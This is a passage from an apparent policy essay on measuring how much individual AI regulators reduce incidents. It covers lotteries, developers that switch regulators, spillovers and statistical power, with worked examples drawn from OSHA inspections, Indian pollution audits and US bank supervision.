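A regulator can still use the results of random inspections to decide where to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a federal programme that assigned some OSHA inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, they found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted benefit.

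### Developers that ignore the draw

Some developers will not do what the draw tells them. Suppose officials use a lottery to offer free oversight by Regulator A. Of the developers that win, 70% use A, and of those that lose, 10% hire A anyway. Incidents are 6% lower among all the winners, including the 30% that turned the offer down. The lottery changed the regulator of only 60% of developers, so the effect on those developers must be larger:

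effect on those moved = effect of winning ÷ difference in use = −6% ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = −10%.

Comparing the winners that used A with the winners that refused would reintroduce selection bias. The table gives invented rates per billion sessions that would produce the figures above.

| Developers | Share | Rate if they lose | Rate if they win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A either way | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Use A only if they win | 60% | 50 | 45 |
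| Refuse A either way | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| All | 100% | 50 | 47 |

Lottery winners that use A average about 41 events, 31% fewer than the 60 averaged by winners that refuse. Most of this gap exists because careful developers accept oversight and careless ones don't. All winners together average 47 events, and all losers average 50. Dividing that difference of 3 by 0.6 gives a reduction of 5 events, which is the true effect on developers that used A because they won the lottery.

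In a 1994 *Econometrica* paper, Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist set out the conditions under which this division is valid. The draw must be fair, and winning must affect incidents only by changing who uses regulator A. A developer that tightens its safeguards on hearing that it has won, and then refuses A, breaks this condition. Winning must also not deter any developer that would otherwise have hired A, as it might if the developer resents being told to. One developer's lottery result must not affect another's incidents. Converting the change in incidents to a percentage also assumes that developers that hire A only if they win would otherwise have had the same average incident rate as the losers. Both averages are 50 in the table, but an evaluator could not take that for granted.

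The draw also has to change which regulator many developers use. If it raised use of A only from 10% to 15%, the evaluator would divide the effect of winning by 0.05, which multiplies both the effect and its margin of error by 20. The resulting estimate doesn't cover developers that would refuse A whatever the draw's outcome, and these may be the ones a government worries about most.

In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the reformed group filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues compared pollution at all the plants in each group, whether or not they had filed. Among only the plants that filed, the reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the dirtiest plants in the old system avoided filing. Dividing the overall reduction of 0.21 by the 70% that filed would give a reduction of 0.30 for those plants, but this would be right only if the reform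 had no effect on the rest. The researchers thought it might have affected every plant and did not make this adjustment.

### What assignment would cost

Competition in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market relies on clients being able to leave, and a regulator that gets its clients from a lottery has less reason to do good work. How serious this objection is depends on what developers look for in a regulator. In Gujarat, competition for clients pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one, so plants were probably paying for a clean report. Where a government is good at catching lenient regulators, developers would have to choose on cost and competence, and a lottery would remove that useful competition.

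A lottery can leave developers some choice. Each developer could name three licensed regulators that it would accept, and officials could pick one of them at random. Regulators would still compete to be named. To compare two regulators, the evaluator would use only the developers that named both. Officials could also limit the lottery to a developer's first two years in the market and let it choose freely afterwards.

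A more serious worry is that a regulator with expertise in chatbots may not know how to oversee an agent that runs a laboratory. Italy handled a similar problem by drawing each town's auditor from a list of those qualified for towns of that size. An auditor needs two years as a certified accountant for a municipality of under 5,000 people, but ten years and two earlier municipal appointments for one above 15,000. The evidence on how much experience matters there is mixed. In small towns, Vannutelli found that most of the improvement came where the draw produced a newcomer rather than a veteran, but a later abstract of the same paper also reports larger effects with more expert auditors. Newcomers have fewer ties to the mayor and experts know what to look for, so a shortlist of qualified regulators with no stake in the client seems the right compromise. A shortlist does narrow the result,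 because if only A and B are qualified to oversee laboratory agents, the draw compares only those two regulators, and only on laboratory agents.

Getting to know a particular client also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must first learn a complicated business, and an AI developer's training and deployment systems are surely complicated enough to justify this.

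Developers will also object that a lottery could give a regulator they do not trust access to their secrets. After a single draw, each developer still has one regulator, but repeated draws would give more firms access to its secrets, as would repeat measurements like those in Gujarat. Confidentiality agreements and restricted access can reduce the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise it so that auditors never see the original. These measures would protect secrets whether developers choose their regulators or are assigned them, but could also make it harder for auditors to find problems.

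A result obtained under random assignment might not hold once developers choose their regulators again. A developer that picked its regulator may cooperate, while one that had no choice may resist. If so, random assignment would understate what the regulator achieves with willing clients. Officials could test this by randomizing twice, first to decide which developers may choose their regulator, and then to assign regulators to the rest. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect of choice itself. The Gujarat experiment similarly compared chosen auditors with assigned ones, but here payment and checking could stay the same in both groups.

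All these objections are weaker if officials limit the lottery to companies that deploy AI. A hospital that uses a note-writing model has fewer technical secrets than the model's developer, and more regulators are likely to understand the hospital's work. But the result would concern only how hospitals use the model, as with staggered starts among deployers.

### Who should pick an AI developer's auditor

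Several proposals would weaken or end AI companies' control over who checks them, mostly to prevent conflicts of interest rather than to make measurement easier. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes an early one, by the researcher Deb Raji, for a board that would certify auditors and oversee their work. The auditors would have no contract with the companies they examined, and a government agency would get them the data.

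*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, for example 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. By the paper's estimate, each large company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay assessors who meet published criteria. Brundage and colleagues don't go this far. They recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and say that alternatives to companies paying their own auditors need urgent study.

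The developers disagree with one another, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs. Fathom says Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework supports pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would have each developer hire its own outside auditor. Fathom criticises OpenAI's version for separating developer and tester the least of the proposals it reviews. It also concedes that competition between verifiers suits voluntary oversight better than compulsory oversight.

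Comparisons between assessors can still be unfair when a fund, rather than the developers, decides who assesses whom. A sensible fund would send its best assessors to the riskiest developers, and those assessors would then have the worst-looking records. To avoid this selection bias, the fund would have to choose at random among the assessors qualified for each job.

Governments can run such a system routinely. In eastern India, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) excused some moderately polluting industries from routine inspection if they submitted a yearly audit. The board picks the auditor at random from its own panel and pays the fee. Gujarat's board issued new guidelines based on the research there, according to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* The Comptroller and Auditor General of India describes Gujarat's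 board as assigning auditors to plants every year. But politicians can undo such rules. In December 2019, Italy's larger municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

Insurance is the main alternative to changing who picks the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs have a financial reason to go easy on the developers that select and pay them, and that governments should require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has reason to examine even the customers it wants to keep carefully. It would also keep records of claims, which are harder to hide than entries in a developer's log. But an insurer can charge a risky developer more or refuse to cover it, so a low rate of claims could mean that the insurer made its customers safer or only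 that it picked safe ones.

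## Developers that change regulators

Even if no government is willing to run a lottery, some developers will still change regulators, and each change shows how the same developer performs under two regulators. Permanent features of the developer, such as careful managers or a risky line of business, are present under both, so they can't explain a difference in performance.

### One developer that moves

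Economists developed the method to study wages. A company's wages may be high because it pays any given worker more, or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, 1999) separated the two explanations using records of over one million French workers at more than 500,000 employers. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that the method relies on people who change jobs. If pay falls when people leave company 1 for company 2, and rises by the same percentage when others move the opposite way, company 1 pays more for the same people.

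With developers in place of workers and regulators in place of employers, the model is

log(rate) = client effect + regulator effect + period effect + error.

The client effect covers everything about a developer that stays the same over time. The regulator effect is the same for all of a regulator's clients, and the period effect is the same for every developer in a given year. The error term covers everything else. Because the model uses logarithms, each effect is a percentage change in the incident rate.

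In this example, developer L moves from Regulator B to Regulator A, while J and K keep the same regulators. The figures are precursor events per billion sessions.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 ÷ year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 28 (under A) | 21 (under A) | 0.75 |
| K | 60 (under B) | 45 (under B) | 0.75 |
| L | 50 (under B) | 30 (under A) | 0.60 |

J and K both improve by 25%, which is the period effect. L would therefore have fallen from 50 events to 37.5 if it had stayed with B, but it fell to 30. Since 30 ÷ 37.5 = 0.8, a developer has 20% fewer events under A than under B. In year 1, J would have had 28 ÷ 0.8 = 35 events under B. J had 32 fewer events than K that year, so A accounts for 7 of them and differences between the developers account for the other 25.

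With a single move, the model is the same as difference-in-differences in percentages. It is more useful when developers move among several regulators in different years. If no developer has moved between regulators A and B, but some have moved between A and C and others between B and C, an evaluator can add the two differences to compare A with B. The model estimates only differences between regulators, so it can't show whether A is better than no regulator unless some developers have spent time without one.

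### Banks whose examiners took turns

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from American banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors: the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer. Under a 1994 law meant to cut red tape, the state and federal supervisors took turns examining most healthy banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for changes that affected all banks in a given quarter.

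On average, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state examiners did (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.12). That is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but 45% of the upgrades, so ratings tended to worsen on federal visits and recover on state ones. Changes in the banks' condition are unlikely to explain this pattern. Federal and state examiners took turns on a schedule, so banks would have had to deteriorate whenever a federal visit was due.

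The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected to an earlier draft by Agarwal and colleagues, arguing that a joint rating can't be credited to one agency because state and federal examiners share information and often examine banks together. Agarwal and colleagues report the same result when they exclude the larger banks, which examiners usually visit jointly. Consultation probably also brings state and federal ratings closer together, in which case the examiners' independent judgements differ by more than 0.095.

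CSBS had a stronger argument when it rejected the presumption that a harsher rating must be correct. A rating is an examiner's judgement, and the rotation shows only that one group judges more harshly. To find out which group prevents more harm, an evaluator needs an outcome that the examiners don't assign themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported slightly lower profits when federal examiners took their turn supervising them. The share of non-performing loans (roughly, those at least 90 days overdue) was also 0.04 percentage points higher, against an average of 1.16%. This was probably a detection effect, with examiners making banks admit to existing problems, rather than a sign that the loans had got worse. Some of the figures began to shift in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, so part of the stricter federal supervisor's influence showed up during the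 more lenient state supervisor's turn.

Bank failures are harder to hide, but they take years to develop, and by then both supervisors have usually examined the bank. States with a larger gap in ratings had more failures, and banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a sign that leniency delayed repairs, though they accept that a causal reading needs further assumptions. The gap was also larger where unemployment was high, and a weak local economy can cause banks to fail whoever examines them. In the 2013 version, the researchers wrote that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but the abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that it may.

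Counting failures can even make the better supervisor look worse. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that stricter supervision during the global financial crisis made banks recognise more losses, made closure faster and more likely, and reduced the cost to the FDIC when a bank failed. A ranking by number of failures would therefore have penalised the supervisors that were saving money. Similarly, an AI regulator that makes clients withdraw faulty agents early would score badly if officials counted withdrawals as failures.

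### Who decides when to move, and where

The banks' schedule set both the date of each change and the next supervisor. In most other changes, the client chooses at least one of the two.

| Change of overseer | Who or what sets the date | Who picks the next overseer |
|---|---|---|
| State-chartered banks taking turns | Schedule | Schedule |
| Mandatory rotation of audit firms | Law sets the latest date | Client |
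| Collapse of an audit firm | Collapse | Client |
| Bank changing its charter | Client | Client |
| Ship changing its classification society | Owner | Owner |

Bonhomme and colleagues call the model's central assumption exogenous mobility. Moves may depend on the lasting client and regulator effects, so careful developers can prefer strict regulators, but moves must be unrelated to the error term. The assumption fails if a developer changes regulators after an unusually bad year (Ashenfelter's dip) or just before launching a risky product. If B starts to demand fuller logs and a client leaves for A to avoid them, the client's recorded rate falls and A gets undeserved credit.

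Bank ratings show how misleading an improvement after a change of regulator can be. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied banks that switched between national and state charters, which changes the agencies that rate them. Among banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of the national banks and half of the state banks that switched. Safer banks might find it easier to switch, so Rezende used differences in supervisors' fees, calculated from a bank's size alone, as a reason for switching unrelated to the bank's condition. Switching in either direction still improved ratings, but among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were more likely to fail.

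The basic model can't produce gains in both directions. If state examiners were simply more lenient, banks moving to them would gain and banks leaving them would lose by the same amount. Rezende's results suggest instead that supervisors go easy on new arrivals. Where clients move both ways, an evaluator can separate the two effects. Let d be B's effect minus A's, and let w be the effect of moving to any new regulator:

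change on moving from A to B = w + d

change on moving from B to A = w − d.

If the log rate of recorded incidents falls by 0.10 on moves to B and by 0.30 on moves to A, then w, the change that comes with any move, is −0.20, and d, the difference between the regulators, is 0.10. Developers therefore have about 10% fewer recorded incidents under A than under B. These estimates are valid only if w is the same in both directions.

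Sometimes a client changes regulators because it knows its current one is about to downgrade it. In 2008, Colonial Bank switched to a state charter while its national supervisor was preparing to downgrade it. The bank failed in 2009 under its new supervisors, although many of the bad loans were probably made before the switch.

Shipowners can also leave a bad history behind by changing classification societies, the private bodies they pay to inspect ships and certify their condition. The tanker Erika moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998 and broke up off Brittany in December 1999 with a badly corroded hull. A table of wrecks by society would attribute the wreck to RINA alone, though much of the corrosion must have developed before the move. The EU later required the old society to send a ship's full history to the new one. AI regulators could transfer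 a developer's incident logs in the same way, which would also give evaluators comparable records from before and after a move.

### Clients that had no choice about leaving

In 2002 the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its remaining clients had to find another auditor. The forced switch removes much of the concern about why they left, but not about which auditor they chose. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *The Ultimate Form of Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, found that companies for which switching was costly were more likely to follow their old audit team to its new firm, while those with more serious conflicts of interest between managers and owners were more likely to switch to a different team.

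Many Andersen clients changed audit firms without necessarily changing auditors. In the United States, KPMG and Ernst & Young bought Andersen offices and gained most of its clients with them, according to Accountancy Age's *The impact of another Andersen*. In Britain, Deloitte took over Andersen's practice and kept 74% of the former clients that Abidin (2006) traced. Similarly, if a private AI regulator closed and a rival hired its staff, records would show dozens of developers changing regulators, but the same people would still inspect many of them.

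Blouin and colleagues looked separately at companies that broke with Andersen and had extreme discretionary accruals, a possible sign of manipulated profits. Their accounts did not improve significantly after the change. This is evidence against the idea that a new auditor improves poor accounts, but it doesn't settle whether regular rotation is useful. *Mandatory Audit Firm Turnover, Financial Reporting Quality, and Client Bargaining Power* notes that Andersen's failure also made auditors more sceptical in general. Andersen's former clients also had to move only once, so their new auditors could hope to keep them for decades.

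Since 2016, EU rules have generally limited an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, and Italy has required auditor rotation since the 1970s. In a 2015 study of Italian companies, Mara Cameran and three colleagues found that new auditors worked more hours than normal in the first year, but the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. An evaluator who looked only at an AI regulator's first year with a client could likewise mistake unfamiliarity with that client for a lack of skill.

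### Repairs that stay behind

The more durable a regulator's improvements are, the less a developer's incident rate shows about them after it leaves. Suppose a developer has 50 incidents per billion sessions under regulator B and 40 after moving to regulator A, and then returns to B. If A's repairs all disappear, the rate goes back to 50. If half of the improvement lasts, the rate is 45, and comparing that year with the year under A suggests that A cuts incidents by only 11% instead of 20%. If A's repairs are permanent, the rate stays at 40 and the return shows no difference between the regulators.

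An incident rate depends on software and habits that developers keep when they change regulators, so the previous regulator can still affect it. Bank ratings are less exposed to this problem because an examiner makes a new judgement on each visit. The basic model leaves out any influence of the previous regulator. Bonhomme and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of the model to Swedish wages and found that past employers affect pay.

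An evaluator can add a term for the previous regulator, or leave out the first year after each move. Longer stays with each regulator reduce the problems caused by lasting repairs and inexperience, but they leave fewer moves to analyse. Over six years, 12 developers make 60 moves if they change regulator every year, but only 12 if they each change once, after three years.

Rotation can also weaken the oversight that it is supposed to measure. The banks' two supervisors used to examine them over the same period. After the supervisors began to take turns, state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points compared with those of similar national banks and savings institutions, and their reported share of non-performing loans fell by 0.15 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to more lenient supervision, since the tougher examiner now came half as often. An AI regulator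 that will lose a client next year might also not start a repair that takes two years.

### Too few moves

If some regulators oversee only chatbots and others only laboratory agents, and no developer has ever moved between the two groups, the model can't compare regulators in one group with those in the other. Rating all the laboratory regulators as worse and their clients as safer by the same amount would not change the predicted rates. One move is enough to connect the groups, but then the comparison between them depends on a single developer.

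In the earlier example, L alone showed that A was better than B. If each of the three developers served a billion sessions a year, chance variation in the counts would give the 20% reduction a 95% confidence interval from 54% fewer events to 39% more. With ten developers like J, ten like K and ten like L, the interval would run from 33% fewer to 5% fewer.

An estimate based on thousands of clients can still be imprecise if few of them change regulators. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 11,628 banks and savings institutions of all kinds, including national banks, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises. Before comparing each bank with itself, they estimated that the OCC's ratings were 0.135 points worse than the states', with a standard error of 0.026. Once they made that comparison, only institutions that had changed charter could provide information about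 the OCC. The estimate became −0.029 and the standard error rose to 0.143, so the OCC could be much stricter or much more lenient than the states.

Noise also makes regulators look more different from one another than they are, because a regulator that few developers join or leave can get an extreme estimate by chance. In wage data from five countries presented by Bonhomme and colleagues, employers appeared to explain 12% to 24% of the variation in pay before a correction for noise, and 5% to 17% after it. The usual standard errors may understate the uncertainty. In *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, Jochmans and Weidner (2016) found that conventional standard errors for teachers' effects in a weakly connected network in North Carolina were about 40% too small on average.

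A regulator's effect may also vary between its teams. Cameran, Campa and Francis (2022), in *The Relative Importance of Auditor Characteristics Versus Client Factors*, found that the choice of audit firm helped to explain audit quality among British listed companies, but that offices and partners within a firm also differed significantly. L's move from B to A may therefore show only the difference between one team at B and one team at A. A regulator's licence covers all its teams, so officials would want to see moves that involved several of them.

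## When one regulator's work changes other developers

Matching, difference-in-differences, lotteries and changes of regulator all rely on the no-interference assumption, which here means that Regulator A's work does not affect developers that are not its clients. An effect on those developers is called a spillover. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) note in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* that most evaluators make this assumption because it keeps the analysis manageable, and that it is often unrealistic when people or firms interact.

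If Regulator A publishes a test for agents that delete files without permission, Regulator B's clients can run it the next day. An engineer who built a monitoring system to satisfy A may take a job with a rival, and rivals can copy a safeguard once its maker describes it in public. Developers also share information formally. *FMF Information Sharing* reports that in March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to try sharing with companies outside the forum. A flaw that A finds in one client's model could therefore lead several competitors to fix their own models.

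### A regulator's work inside the industry trend

Suppose that without Regulator A, all developers would have 50 precursor events per billion sessions. A cuts its clients' rate by 20%, to 40, and its published tests cut everyone else's by 8%, to 46. An evaluator who compares the two groups gets

40 ÷ 46 = 0.80 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.87,

which is a reduction of 13%. The evaluator treats the 8% improvement among other developers as an industry trend that would have happened anyway, although A caused all of it. If each group serves a billion sessions, A prevented 14 events (10 among its clients and 4 elsewhere), but the comparison credits it with only 6.

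Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, derives the general rule:

difference-in-differences estimate = total effect on clients − average spillover on the comparison group.

Here the difference is −10 − (−4) = −6. Assigning developers by lottery does not solve the problem, because those that lose can still read A's tests. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that spillovers onto the untreated group can even make an effective programme look useless.

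The 13% still measures the effect of hiring A on a single developer. A developer deciding whether to hire A will get the published tests either way, so it is choosing between a rate of 46 and a rate of 40. Butts calls this the switching effect, meaning the effect of changing one unit's treatment while everyone else's stays the same. It doesn't suit a government's decision about whether to keep the regulator, because the published tests would disappear along with A.

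### Risk that moves elsewhere

Spillovers can also make a regulator look better than it is. Suppose A's clients and B's clients each have 100 precursor events a year, and A makes its clients stop offering a risky kind of agent that causes 20 of theirs. Most of the customers take the same work to B's clients, whose regulator is more lenient, and 15 of the events happen there instead. A's clients now have 80 events and B's have 115. With little change in total sessions, A appears to have cut events by 30% (80 ÷ 115 ≈ 0.70), but the total fell only 2.5%, from 200 to 195. If B's clients had weaker safeguards and the same work caused 25 events there, the total would have risen to 205, and A would appear to have cut events by 36% (80 ÷ 125 = 0.64).

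A Chinese energy-saving programme also affected firms it did not regulate. It covered the largest energy users in the most energy-intensive industries. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that these firms used about 16% less energy than comparable unregulated firms after the programme began. They used less because they produced about 20% less, not because they became more efficient. Unregulated companies in the same conglomerates raised their output, offsetting 40% of the decline, and unrelated competitors grew too. Allowing for the programme's effect on unregulated firms lowered the estimated fall in the regulated firms' output from 20% to 14%. Total energy use fell by about 4%. Official assessments, based only on the regulated firms' energy use over time, had found the programme effective and encouraged the government to expand it.

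An AI developer could similarly move a risky product to a subsidiary that has a different regulator. To catch this, an evaluator would need to count incidents among regulator A's clients, across the whole corporate group, and preferably across the market.

### OSHA's press releases

The best-known measurement of a regulator's effect on firms it did not visit is in *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), which studied press releases from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not announce the rule publicly, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below the cutoff. A workplace fined $41,000 should be much like one fined $39,000, except that it was more likely to appear in the local newspaper and the trade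 press. *Regulation by Shaming* used this difference to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others nearby in the same sector.

The offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the probability of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections within 5 kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations on average when the original fine was just above the cutoff. Johnson divided this drop in violations by the rise in probability, as one would for a lottery that some developers ignore, and got about 1.7 fewer violations per press release, a 73% reduction from the average of 2.3. Earlier research cited in Johnson's 2017 draft found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28% to 48%.

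The 73% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to more than 100%. The estimate for workplaces within 50 kilometres is smaller and somewhat more precise, at 30% (about 8% to 52%). That area contains so many workplaces that, by Johnson's calculation, OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft conservatively put the number at 40 or more, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that publicity changed other firms' behaviour.

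The study also shows how much using nearby workplaces as a comparison group can understate an effect. At later inspections, workplaces fined just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations than those fined just below it, while their neighbours had 0.4 fewer. An evaluator who compared the fined workplaces with their neighbours would have estimated the effect at about 1.0 fewer violations.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that publicity brought no improvement in areas where unions were weak, probably because workers there could not use the bad news to demand safer conditions. The effect of a critical report about an AI developer might similarly depend on whether customers or staff can act on it.

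This kind of spillover is hard to measure because publicity can also change what officials detect. OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and many inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis with inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Fines at nearby workplaces fell by about 43%, close to the 45% for all inspections, though the estimate was less certain. But *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry after a press release. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. If publicity about one of A's clients had the same effect on other developers, their recorded incidents could rise while their systems became safer. Comparing recorded incidents would then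 make A look more effective than comparing true rates would.

The effects of inspections without publicity seem to have spread much less. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used OSHA's randomly assigned inspections to study workplaces that OSHA did not pick. Each inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.2% at the same company's other sites over four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. Effects on other companies were too small to detect. The two studies measured different outcomes, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it implies that an evaluator should worry more about spillovers when an AI regulator publishes its findings than when it reports privately to its clients.

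### Measuring the spillover

An evaluator can sometimes find groups of companies, or clusters, whose members affect one another but not outsiders. Officials can then randomly assign oversight to whole clusters instead of single companies. They can also vary the share of each cluster that comes under oversight, which statisticians call a randomised saturation design.

Suppose hospitals in 60 regions use AI to draft medical notes, and staff and working habits move between hospitals within a region but rarely between regions. By lot, Regulator A oversees no hospitals in 20 of the regions, half of them in another 20 and all of them in the rest. These are the incident rates:

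| Share of hospitals overseen | Overseen hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Half | 40 | 46 |
| All | 38 | – |

Within the half-overseen regions, the incident figures are 40 for overseen hospitals and 46 for their neighbours, which gives the misleading 13% again. The regions without oversight supply the missing comparison figure of 50. Compared with that figure, A reduced incidents by 20% at the hospitals it oversaw and by 8% at their neighbours. Overseeing every hospital in a region reduced incidents by 24%, because overseen hospitals also learn from one another. If officials had assigned oversight only by whole region, they would have found the 24% reduction but could not have told how much of it came from spillovers.

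In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment of this kind on a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose which individuals would get it. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than people outside it. But Crépon and colleagues concluded that some of this gain came at the expense of job seekers who got no help, and that the programme had very little net benefit. With a simple lottery within each town, they would have measured the gain but not the harm to other job seekers.

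Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) prove in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that the better such a design measures spillovers, the less power it has to detect the average effect of treatment. An evaluator with few clusters may have to choose which of the two to measure well.

When officials cannot assign treatment at random, Butts suggests grouping the comparison units into rings by their distance from the treated units. The farthest units, which spillovers do not reach, show what would have happened without the treatment, and the change in each nearer ring relative to them measures the spillover at that distance. The choice of ring can change a study's conclusion, as Butts shows by revisiting two studies of US Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study used comparison neighbourhoods that were mostly far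 away and found that the zones significantly reduced poverty. The other used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the zones also reduced poverty just outside their borders.

Butts mentions supply chains and social networks as alternatives to geographic distance. For AI developers, the nearest ring might contain companies that exchange vulnerability reports with A's clients, and the next might contain those that only read A's publications. But the most isolated developers are probably also the most different from A's clients. A small company that trains models for one language and shares nothing with the large developers would be free of spillovers, but its incident rate might follow a different trend.

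### When every developer is in one cluster

The leading developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and sell to the same customers worldwide. If A's work reaches all of them, they form a single cluster with no distant ring for comparison, so neither approach can work.

Celli and colleagues propose forecasting in such cases. The evaluator uses records from before the regulator arrived to predict what each developer's rate would have been without the regulator, then compares the prediction with the actual rate. This method needs no unaffected developers and no knowledge of how spillovers occur. It assumes that the earlier pattern would have continued without the regulator, which they consider more credible in the short term than over many years. In AI, this is a strong assumption even over one year, because a new generation of models can change both the hazard and the kind of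 use.

Cluster designs are better suited to companies that deploy AI, as in the hospital example, but spillovers can still occur between clusters that use the same model. If regulator A gets an overseen hospital to report a fault and the developer fixes the model for everyone, comparing regions misses the gain, just as comparing states does. Hospitals could instead be clustered by the model they use, but there may be only a handful of models.

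The table shows which of the three questions from the start each design can still answer when spillovers exist.

| Design | This regulator or none? | Regulator A or B? | The whole regime or none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients against others in the same cluster | Only what one developer gains by joining | Only benefits that stay with clients | No |
| Clients against developers out of reach | Yes, if trends are parallel | Not cleanly, if A and B affect each other's clients | Yes, if the law does not affect the distant developers |
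| Lottery across clusters | Yes | Yes, if some clusters go wholly to A and others to B | Yes, for a pilot that covers whole clusters |
| Forecast from earlier years | In the short term, if nothing else changes | No, if both start together | In the short term, if nothing else changes |

For the leading developers, only the first and last rows are realistic. A licensing authority would probably rely on the first and compare A's clients with B's, which could lead it to revoke the wrong licence. Suppose each regulator cuts its own clients' rate by 20%, and A also publishes tests that cut everyone's rate by a further 8%. Both groups' rates fall from 50 to 36.8, so the two regulators look equally good. If the authority revoked A's licence and nobody replaced the tests when they stopped working on newer models, the rate would rise to 40 for all developers, including those that were already B's clients.

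## Few developers and rare incidents

Even with a fair lottery and no spillovers, an evaluator needs enough incidents to tell a real reduction from luck. Statisticians estimate the number needed with a power calculation. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They count an effect as detected if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 5% of the time.

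### How many incidents a claim needs

Suppose Regulator A's clients and a comparison group each have exposure y, with true incident rates of λ₁ and λ₀ respectively. Suppose also that incidents are independent, so that one does not make another more likely. The variance of each group's incident count then equals its expected value, so the difference between the two recorded rates has a standard error of √((λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ y).

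To pass a two-sided 5% test, the recorded difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting λ₀ − λ₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for y gives

y = 7.84 × (λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)².

Hayes and Bennett published this formula in 1999, and researchers used it to plan a trial of water treatment in Ethiopia, *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*. Multiplying y by λ₀ converts exposure into incidents. If Regulator A cuts the rate by a fraction c, then

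incidents needed in the comparison group = 7.84 × (2 − c) ÷ c².

For a 20% cut, this is 7.84 × 1.8 ÷ 0.04, or about 350 incidents. For a 50% cut, it is 7.84 × 1.5 ÷ 0.25, or about 47. Detecting small effects takes many more incidents because c is squared, so a 10% cut requires about 1,490.

If precursor events occur 50 times per billion sessions, observing 350 of them requires 7 billion sessions in each group, which a few large developers could serve in a year. If serious incidents occur once per 10 billion sessions, observing 350 of them requires 3.5 trillion sessions.

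### One fault, many incidents

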